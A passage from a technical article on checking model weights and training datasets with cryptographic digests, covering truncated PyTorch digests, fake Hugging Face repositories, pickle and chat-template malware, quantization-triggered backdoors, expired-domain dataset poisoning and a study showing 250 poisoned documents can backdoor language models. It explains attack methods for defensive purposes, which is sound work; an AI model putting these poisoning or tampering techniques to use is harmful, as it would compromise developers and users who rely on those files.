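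PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and running models, has a loader that reads the expected digest from the file's name. The table compares the five arrangements.

| Source | Digest | Files covered | Origin of the expected digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, small files | Git's SHA-1 | Configuration, code, small tokenizer files | The hub |
| Hugging Face, large files | SHA-256, plus a Xet hash | Mainly weights | The hub |
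| Ollama | SHA-256 | Every layer | The registry's manifest |
| Meta | MD5 | Weights, parameters, tokenizer | A checklist supplied with the files |
| PyTorch | Start of SHA-256 | One file of weights | The file's name |

### Eight characters of SHA-256

A typical PyTorch file name is resnet18-bfd8deac.pth, where "bfd8deac" is the start of the file's SHA-256 digest. According to the documentation of an early version, in a copy kept by Google, the name should contain "the first eight or more digits" of the digest to ensure unique names and verify the contents. Publishers have usually used only eight. In Debian's *hub.py*, the pattern that finds the digest in the name has no minimum length.

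Eight hexadecimal characters hold 32 bits, as many as a CRC32 checksum, which is plenty for accidents.

A forger, however, needs only about 2^32 trials to match the name of an existing file. The forger makes a harmful version with a few spare bytes near the end that the loader ignores, then tries different values for those bytes. SHA-256 processes a file in order, so the forger can hash everything before the last block once and save the state. Each trial then requires hashing only the last block, whatever the size of the file. A core that hashes 2 gigabytes a second can process 31 million 64-byte blocks a second, so 2^32 trials take a little over two minutes.

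| Characters kept | Random damage passes | Outsider matching an existing file | Author preparing two files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 2^32 | 2^16 |
| 16 | 1 in 2^64 | 2^64 | 2^32 |
| 32 | 1 in 2^128 | 2^128 | 2^64 |
| 64 (full digest) | 1 in 2^256 | 2^256 | 2^128 |

The arrangement is otherwise good. Libraries often have the download address, including the digest, in their own source code, which users install separately, so an intruder who controls only the download server can't change the digest used for the check. If the file name included all 64 characters of the digest, the intruder would have no practical way to make a different file that passes.

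The check is also optional, and it is off by default in PyTorch and in PaddlePaddle's *load_state_dict_from_url*, which uses the same naming rule. With the check off, even an accidental mismatch can go unnoticed. In August 2023, PyTorch (2023) merged a fix for the image model EfficientNet-B0, whose weights did not match the digest in their file name.

### A procedure, with an example

A careful check of a model takes seven steps:

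1. Fix the exact revision. On Hugging Face, this means the full 40-character commit ID. A branch name such as "main" can point to different files tomorrow.
2. Get the digests, or the identity of the signer, through a second channel, such as the publisher's own website or a record from an earlier download. Confirm the exact name of the repository there too.
3. Download into an empty folder and hash every file, including the configuration, tokenizer, chat template and code.
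4. Reject the model if any file is missing or if there is one that the list doesn't mention.
5. If the publisher signs its models, for example in the OpenSSF format, verify the signature against the expected identity.
6. Record a SHA-256 digest of every file, with the revision and the date. Add a second digest only for a reason that one can write down beside it.
7. Check the files against this record again when loading them.

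An MD5 checklist can cover a model that is split into several files. kiddobellamy posted one, *Llama_Vision / checklist.chk*, with a copy of Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct on Hugging Face. It lists ten files: eight weight files, consolidated.00.pth to consolidated.07.pth, plus params.json and tokenizer.model. The first line gives 7e4678dca0c921d8e499725e1bbbc5ef as the digest of consolidated.00.pth.

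The web page shows the commit as a5cdac2. That abbreviation has only 28 bits, so the user should look up the full ID and download that revision.

The user shouldn't rely on the checklist in the repository, because whoever uploaded the weights also uploaded the checklist. Meta is the second channel here. If the checklist from Meta's own download has the same ten lines, the user can trust those lines no matter who hosts the files. If Meta's own Hugging Face repository has the same files, its SHA-256 digests are a stronger reference for the weights.

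Next, the user hashes all ten files with both MD5 and SHA-256 and compares the MD5 digests with Meta's. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 90 billion weights is about 180 gigabytes, so hashing it with SHA-256 takes about a minute and a half on one fast core if the drive can read that fast. The checklist has no signature to verify.

Finally, the user records ten SHA-256 digests. Also keeping the MD5 digests makes sense in this case because they connect the user's record to the one Meta published. That reason doesn't apply to a model whose publisher already lists SHA-256 digests.

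The next table shows why the user needs a strict record. The middle column shows what happens when the user runs `md5sum` on the checklist in the folder.

| Change to the folder | Checklist in the folder | User's own strict record |
|---|---|---|
| consolidated.03.pth stops halfway | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| consolidated.07.pth is missing | Error | Rejected |
| Someone adds a file of Python code | Passes | Rejected |
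| Someone alters params.json and its line in the checklist | Passes | Mismatch |

### Lookalike repositories

The procedure fails if the user starts with the wrong repository. In spring 2026, attackers copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal data from text, into a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the repository showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated the figure. Users who followed its instructions ran a script that, on Windows, installed a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Every file would have matched the hub's digests. A link from OpenAI's site would have led to openai/privacy-filter instead.

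Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes a campaign that began in September 2026. The security firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories presented as small test versions of the Qwen2 model. The most popular had 28,412 downloads and contained only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, without a model. Hugging Face's automatic scanners had not flagged it.

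An attacker may also take over a genuine name. If a developer deletes or renames an account and the hub lets someone else register the old name, programs that still use that name will download from the new owner. A fixed commit ID protects against this, because the new repository either lacks that commit or has the same files under it. To put different files under the same commit ID, the new owner would need a second preimage for SHA-1.

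### Code that runs on loading

Model files in Python's pickle format, which older PyTorch files use, can contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports on models that opened a reverse shell this way, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's computer. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes another, a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file disguised as a language model. People downloaded it 108 times in three days.

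Digests can't show whether a pickle file contains dangerous instructions. A format such as safetensors, which can't contain instructions, avoids this problem for the weights. PyTorch has also blocked most pickled instructions by default since version 2.6.

Other files can still contain code. The `trust_remote_code` setting in Hugging Face's libraries lets a model supply its own Python code. The fake Qwen2 models depended on it. So did a fake Llama model from November 2026, whose configuration file directed the loader to the attacker's Python files, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). A user who hashes only the weights could miss such a change to a genuine model, which is why step 3 includes the configuration.

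### Changes between checking and loading

A check is useful only if the program loads the same bytes that the user checked. Researchers at Zafran Security found a flaw of this kind in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. The library made two requests to the hub. It checked the configuration from the first request for custom code, then loaded what the second request returned. An attacker who changed the configuration between the requests could run code without the user's permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* puts the time between the requests at about 0.3 seconds. It is hard to time the change for one victim, but an attacker could switch the file in a popular repository back and forth and catch some downloads by chance.

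With a fixed commit ID, both requests would return the same version, so this attack would fail. A fixed ID would not have protected users from a related flaw, in which the library mistakenly built the file name "None.py" and ran any file with that name without the user's approval. Hugging Face fixed both flaws in version 0.38.0.

The same gap exists on a user's own computer. Many loaders read parts of a large file as they need them instead of copying it all into memory at once, so someone with write access could alter the file after the check. The simplest defense is to make the folder read-only for everyone, including the account that runs the model, before hashing the file. Linux's fs-verity feature stores a Merkle tree for a file and checks each part against the tree whenever a program reads that part.

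Once the weights are in memory, the file's digest no longer protects them. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto presented GPUHammer, an attack on the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor. A program that repeatedly accesses some rows of memory can flip bits in neighboring rows that belong to someone else. One flipped bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

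The attacker has to run code on the same processor, so the attack mostly endangers people who share hardware. The usual defense is error-correcting memory, which can repair single flipped bits. Hashing the file again would not detect the attack.

### Quantized and converted copies

Many people run quantized models, which store each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Quantizing changes nearly every byte, so the original publisher's digests can't be used to check the quantized file. Even converting the weights to another format without changing any numbers produces a file with a different digest.

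A converted copy therefore needs its own digests, and also a record of how someone made it:

- the original's repository, commit ID and SHA-256 digests
- the conversion program and its exact version
- the quantization type and all other settings
- the digest of any sample text that the program used to choose the rounding

With a record of how a model file was converted, a second person can repeat the conversion and compare the digests of the two copies. If the digests match, the user no longer has to trust whoever made the first copy. The digests may differ for harmless reasons, such as a date in the file's metadata, so if they don't match, the second person has to compare the weights directly.

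Converting a model without tampering can still produce a harmful one. *Mind the Gap* demonstrates an attack on GGUF, a single-file model format used by Ollama and llama.cpp. Quantizing rounds weights, so many original values become the same quantized value. In a simple scheme that rounds to the nearest tenth, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can first train a model that misbehaves when quantized, then adjust its full-precision weights, keeping them within the ranges that round to the same values, until the full-precision model seems harmless. The attack worked on three language models and nine GGUF quantization types.

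Someone could test the original model, find it safe, convert it correctly and still end up with a malicious quantized copy whose records are all in order. The only remedy is to test the quantized copy as well. The same applies to any model that its developer, or someone with access to the training, poisoned before release, because the digests will match the poisoned model.

### The Mir2k models

An incident from November 2026 shows how the seven steps work against an attacker who publishes the model. Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k.

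A GGUF file starts with a header and tables that give the position of every array of weights. Loaders read only those positions, so they ignore anything after the last array. Mir2k had put a Windows program there, which gives an attacker remote control of the computer. In one of the two models, the program was compressed, which hid it from antivirus software.

At first, nothing started the program. On November 26, Mir2k changed the models' chat templates, which are small scripts that arrange the conversation into the text the model reads. In GGUF, the chat template is part of the model file. The new templates added a hidden instruction to begin every answer with a line of commands. A user who copied and ran that line would extract the program from the model file and start it.

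Pinning the revision would have helped only a little. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that copies from before November 26 contain the program but not the trigger. Someone who had recorded a digest earlier would have noticed that the file had changed, but might have mistaken the change for an ordinary update.

Hashing every file would not have detected the malicious files, because the hub's digests were correct for them. Rejecting extra files would not have helped either, because the program was inside the weights file. A signature from Mir2k would have been valid, and a second digest would also have matched.

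Only the second step had a good chance of stopping the attack. No trusted publisher vouched for these files, and a user who looked for their digests outside the repository would have found none. But this is so common for unofficial conversions of popular models that many people would probably have used the files anyway.

Checking the file's structure would have caught the hidden program directly. The tables show where the last array ends, so any data beyond that point is suspicious. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, checks for this data and for malicious templates, and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. The clean file has a new digest, so it needs the same kind of record as any other converted copy. Safetensors loaders reject files with leftover data, but models in that format can also have a malicious chat template, usually in tokenizer_config.json or chat_template.jinja.

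### Official guidance

Government advice supports most of these steps but gives little guidance on choosing digests. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued joint advice on securing the data used in AI systems. The version from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends checksums and cryptographic hashes to detect changes to data in storage or transit. Its ten best practices don't name a hash function or recommend more than one digest. They also mention checksums and cryptographic hashes together, without warning that a checksum such as CRC32 doesn't protect against deliberate tampering.

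The agencies recommend that the original version of a dataset be signed and that anyone who revises it sign the revision. Applied to models, this would mean that a person who quantizes or fine-tunes one signs the new version under their own name. The agencies also want signatures that can resist quantum computers. Many current signatures rely on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. SHA-256 digests would remain useful, which is another reason to record them even for signed models.

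For models that another organization trained, the agencies want the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. This certification addresses poisoning before release, but it doesn't cover poisoning that the developer doesn't know about.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published newer guidance on the whole supply chain in October 2025, then expanded it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* treats the model as one component alongside training data, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services, and warns that attackers could exploit weaknesses in any of them. It leaves each organization to set priorities from its own risk assessment. For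 a team that downloads models from public hubs, the incidents of 2026 suggest that checking the publisher's identity and the code in the repository should come first, and that adding a second hash function is a much lower priority.

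## Checking datasets

A model's publisher usually hosts all of the model's files, rarely more than a few hundred. A training dataset can consist of billions of files, many of them on servers that the publisher doesn't control. Some of these files change for good reasons, such as when a website shrinks its images, a publisher corrects a label, or someone asks for their photograph to be removed. A digest doesn't show whether a change was made for one of these reasons or as part of an attack.

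### Datasets made of links

Many image datasets are only indexes. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion web addresses with a caption for each image, and users download the images from the original websites. The publisher therefore doesn't have to store several hundred terabytes or distribute pictures that may be private or under copyright. But the index fixes only the addresses and captions, so users get whatever the websites return on the day they download.

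*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this. When a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can buy it. The buyer can then send different images to everyone who later requests them from that domain. The publisher's index stays the same, and people who downloaded the dataset earlier are unaffected.

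To measure the risk, the researchers looked up the domains in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centers. If all four lookups failed, they counted the domain as expired and checked whether it was for sale. They later added three newer datasets. The table shows some of the datasets, with their digests as they were before the researchers warned the publishers.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Digests of the images |
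|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Yes |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Yes |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | No |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | No |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | No |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | Perceptual only |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | No |
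| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 million | 0.24% | 0.02% | No |

An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but even on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images, because domains had expired during the nearly year-long collection.

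Changing a small share of a dataset can be enough to manipulate a model trained on it. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, about 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on that copy. They chose images hosted on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. In 60% of trials, the model misclassified a chosen picture in the way they wanted.

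The researchers also bought six expired domains for each of the original datasets, logged the requests to them, and returned an error instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none.

### Digests for changing images

Digests prevent this attack if the publisher hashes each image when collecting it and the user's software discards any image that doesn't match. PubFig and FaceScrub had such digests, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

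After the warning, six datasets added SHA-256 digests of their images: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to img2dataset for checking the digests. That program made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. But Falcon RefinedWeb, MMC4-FF and OBELISC came out after the warning without digests.

As with archives, digests added years later can't reveal earlier changes, so publishers should compute them from the oldest copy available.

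Requiring an exact digest match also rejects files with harmless changes. The researchers had the original images of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and downloaded the dataset again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million, a third of the dataset, still had the same digest. The other 1.8 million online images had changed, for example because a website had resized or re-encoded them, and a digest check would have rejected them all.

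A perceptual hash, such as the one published with COYO-700M, gives similar values for images that look alike, even if one has been resized. But an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's. If a dataset lists both a cryptographic and a perceptual hash and the software accepts a match on either, the attacker only has to match the perceptual one. It is safer to use the perceptual hash only for sorting. An image that matches only its perceptual hash is probably a resized copy, but the user should treat it as new and unverified.

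### Snapshots taken at the wrong moment

Some datasets avoid links by distributing a complete copy. Wikipedia, for example, regularly publishes a snapshot of all its articles, and many text datasets include it. A digest of the snapshot lets users detect later changes to it, but not any vandalism that was already on the site when Wikipedia made the copy.

An attacker can time such vandalism to enter a snapshot of Wikipedia. Wikipedia copied its articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when each article would be copied to within about 30 minutes. An edit made just before then could enter the snapshot even if an editor removed it soon afterwards. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles, although rate limits and bans would make so large an attack unlikely.

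Storing more digests would not help. The researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding the snapshot back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. A publisher should therefore review a dataset before computing the digests that users will rely on.

### Why sampling is not enough

Checking only a random sample of a billion-file dataset may miss an attack, because an attacker may need to alter very few files. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in a language model.

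The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random words or word fragments. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Larger models train on more clean text, but this did not dilute the effect. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. In another experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor, and the study included no models above 13 billion parameters, so 250 isn't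 a fixed threshold for every model.

Suppose an attacker replaces 250 files in a dataset of a billion after the publisher has recorded their digests. A user who checks a million files at random has a 99.9% chance of missing any given altered file, and about a 78% chance (0.999^250) of missing all 250.

| Files checked | Chance of missing all 250 | Altered files found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78% | 0.25 |
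| 10 million | 8% | 2.5 |
| 100 million | Less than 1 in 200 billion | 25 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 250 |

Even a sample large enough to reveal the attack leaves most of the altered files in place. After checking 100 million files, the user knows that something is wrong, but about 225 poisoned files remain.

At the 2 gigabytes a second assumed earlier for SHA-256, a full check of 300 terabytes takes about 42 hours on one core and under three hours on 16, if the storage is fast enough. Training reads the data anyway, so software can hash each file while loading it.

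Even a full check can't reveal pages that an attacker poisoned before the publisher collected them.

### What data tools record

Croissant is a standard format for describing machine learning datasets. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) provides one SHA-256 field for each file. The field is optional but "strongly recommended" for datasets with version numbers. In several of the specification's examples, this field contains 32 or 40 hexadecimal digits, the lengths of MD5 and SHA-1 digests, instead of the 64 in a SHA-256 digest. Software that compared these values with the file's SHA-256 digest would reject a good file. The Python library's field list, in MLCommons' *Croissant*, also has an MD5 field, so users should check that the SHA-256 field isn't empty.

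DVC, a tool for tracking data alongside code, records the MD5 digest of each file or folder in a small text file. It puts this text file in the project's Git repository and stores the data elsewhere. According to its documentation, MD5 is the only hash function DVC currently supports for this. For some data on outside servers, it instead records an ETag, a version label that the server supplies. An attacker who controls the server can change the data without changing the label.

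Zenodo, a public archive for research data, computes an MD5 digest of each uploaded file, according to its *REST API* documentation. Depositors can't delete files through this interface after publication, and changes go into a new version. The US Genomic Data Commons (GDC) also uses MD5. Its *MD5 Checksum* describes the purpose of the digest as detecting faulty transfers, disk errors and non-malicious changes. CFDE, a US project that links biomedical collections, prefers SHA-256 but accepts files that have only an MD5 digest.

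Hugging Face's Datasets library can compare checksums for downloaded files but doesn't do so by default. Hugging Face's *Builder classes* explains that the default setting, BASIC_CHECKS, skips this step to avoid slowing down the first download. Users have to choose ALL_CHECKS to include it. For large files, users can instead check the SHA-256 digest that the hub records, as with model weights. A Hugging Face employee suggested this to jwkirchenbauer in *File checksums*.

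The library also computes a "fingerprint" of a dataset, but this can't replace a digest of its contents. According to Hugging Face's *The cache*, the library hashes the original data, then combines the result with a hash of each processing step. The fingerprint therefore identifies the steps that were run, and it stays the same if an attacker alters the output afterwards. An older version of the code, in Hugging Face's *Source code for datasets.fingerprint*, uses xxHash, a fast hash function with no resistance to forgery.

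| Tool | Digest of each file | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Croissant | SHA-256, optional | Files without a digest |
| DVC | MD5 | A contributor who prepares two versions |
| Zenodo | MD5 | The same, for copies hosted elsewhere |
| Genomic Data Commons | MD5 | A contributor who prepares two versions |
| CFDE | SHA-256 or MD5 | The same, if a file has only MD5 |
| Hugging Face Datasets | Checksums, not checked by default | Any change to a downloaded file |

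MD5 doesn't protect against two of the four threats described earlier. An attacker could replace both the file and its digest, which a stronger hash function wouldn't prevent either. A contributor could also prepare two versions of a file with the same digest.

With DVC, for example, a contributor might give a research team a harmless archive of images, and the team would commit the archive's MD5 digest to Git. If the contributor can also write to the storage server, they can later replace the archive with a poisoned version made to have the same digest.

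DVC's *Internal Directories and Files* explains that DVC also stores files with the same digest only once. If a team added both versions, DVC would not save the second. Software Heritage's developers found the same problem in their code. In *Changing Keep hash algorithm*, a developer of Arvados, a platform for scientific data, concluded that MD5 was not a good long-term choice for its storage system, Keep.

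In data work, the best reason to record a second digest is having to use MD5. A team in that position can store a SHA-256 digest beside the MD5 digest when the file first arrives. On Zenodo, a depositor can include a list of SHA-256 digests as one of the files.

### One digest for many files

A billion SHA-256 digests take up 32 gigabytes, which is a lot to download for someone who wants to check a few files. A hash tree, the Merkle tree mentioned earlier, avoids this. For four files, A, B, C and D, it works as follows:

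1. Hash each file to get four digests, a, b, c and d.
2. Join a and b and hash them to get ab. Do the same with c and d to get cd.
3. Join ab and cd and hash them. The result is the root, a single digest that covers all four files.

If someone alters file C, c, cd and the root all change. A user who trusts the root and has downloaded only C needs two more digests, d and ab, to check it. The user hashes C to get c, combines it with d to get cd, combines ab with cd and compares the result with the root. In a tree of a billion files, the user needs about 30 extra digests, or 960 bytes.

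Each entry in the tree should combine the file's path, its label or caption, and the digest of its contents. If the entries covered only the contents, an attacker could swap the labels of two images without changing any digest.

DVC uses a simpler version for folders, listing the path and MD5 digest of every file and then hashing the list. OpenFL, a framework for training one model on data held by several organizations, checks items against a root digest as it loads them, according to its *Verifiable Datasets and Data Sources*.

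### Same content, different digest

As with converted models, a dataset's digest can change when the data has not. Two tables with the same rows in a different order have different digests. Compression can also change the digest, because two programs, or two versions of one program, may compress the same data into different bytes, and the gzip format can store a date in the file.

A publisher can avoid false alarms by computing a second digest over a standard form of the data, such as uncompressed text with fixed formatting and rows sorted by identifier. The digest of the compressed file still lets users check the download before opening it.

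Sorting the row digests and hashing the sorted list gives a result that doesn't depend on row order. XORing the digests also ignores order and may seem simpler, but it has two weaknesses that the sorted list avoids. Adding the same new row twice leaves the XOR total unchanged, because the two digests cancel. XOR is also linear, like CRC32, so an attacker who can offer two versions of each of slightly more than 256 rows can solve a set of equations to find a combination with the required total.

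### Deletions and corrections

When a publisher removes or corrects a file, the root changes, and users need a way to tell the new version from a tampered one. The publisher can release a signed list of the changes with each version. A user who has the previous version applies the listed changes, computes the root and compares it with the new version's root. If the two match, nothing outside the list has changed.

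Two versions of the tree are easier to compare if the publisher replaces a deleted file's entry with a marker and leaves the other entries in place. The user can then start at the two roots and follow only the branches that differ. Finding one deletion among a billion files this way means going down about 30 levels.

An old digest can reveal a deleted record if the record was short. Anyone can hash every possible phone number, for example, and look for a match. For such data, the publisher should add a secret random value to each record before hashing it and delete that value together with the record.

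Datasets that grow every day need a different rule. MLCommons gives the example of a stock price dataset with one file per year, whose publisher updates the current year's file daily. It recommends digests for the finished years but none for the current file until the year ends. If the publisher later corrects a past year, the dataset gets a new version number. Users can't verify a file that has no digest yet, so anyone who trains on one should hash their own copy.

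### A procedure for datasets

A team that trains a model on outside data can combine these methods:

1. Download the data once into a local snapshot, and use only that copy for training. Later changes to the websites then have no effect.
2. Compare each file with the publisher's digest if there is one, and record a SHA-256 digest for every file, with its source address and the date.
3. Build a hash tree or manifest over all the entries and sign it. Maruseac (2025), in *From Model to Trust*, describes extending the OpenSSF model-signing format to datasets. For smaller collections, BagIt's requirement that every listed digest match also works well.
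4. Give every deletion or correction a new version with a signed list of changes.
5. Compute separate digests for the processed data, and record how the team made it, as for a converted model.
6. Check every file again before or during training.

Separate digests for raw and processed data help the team find where a change happened. The table is for a team that also keeps a digest of the processed data in its standard form.

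| Event | Raw snapshot | Processed file | Processed content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website resizes an image after the download | Match | Match | Match |
| A disk error damages a raw file after processing | Mismatch | Match | Match |
| Someone compresses the processed data again | Match | Mismatch | Match |
| Someone alters rows in the processed data | Match | Mismatch | Mismatch |

In the last case, the team can process the raw snapshot again and compare the two results row by row to find what changed.
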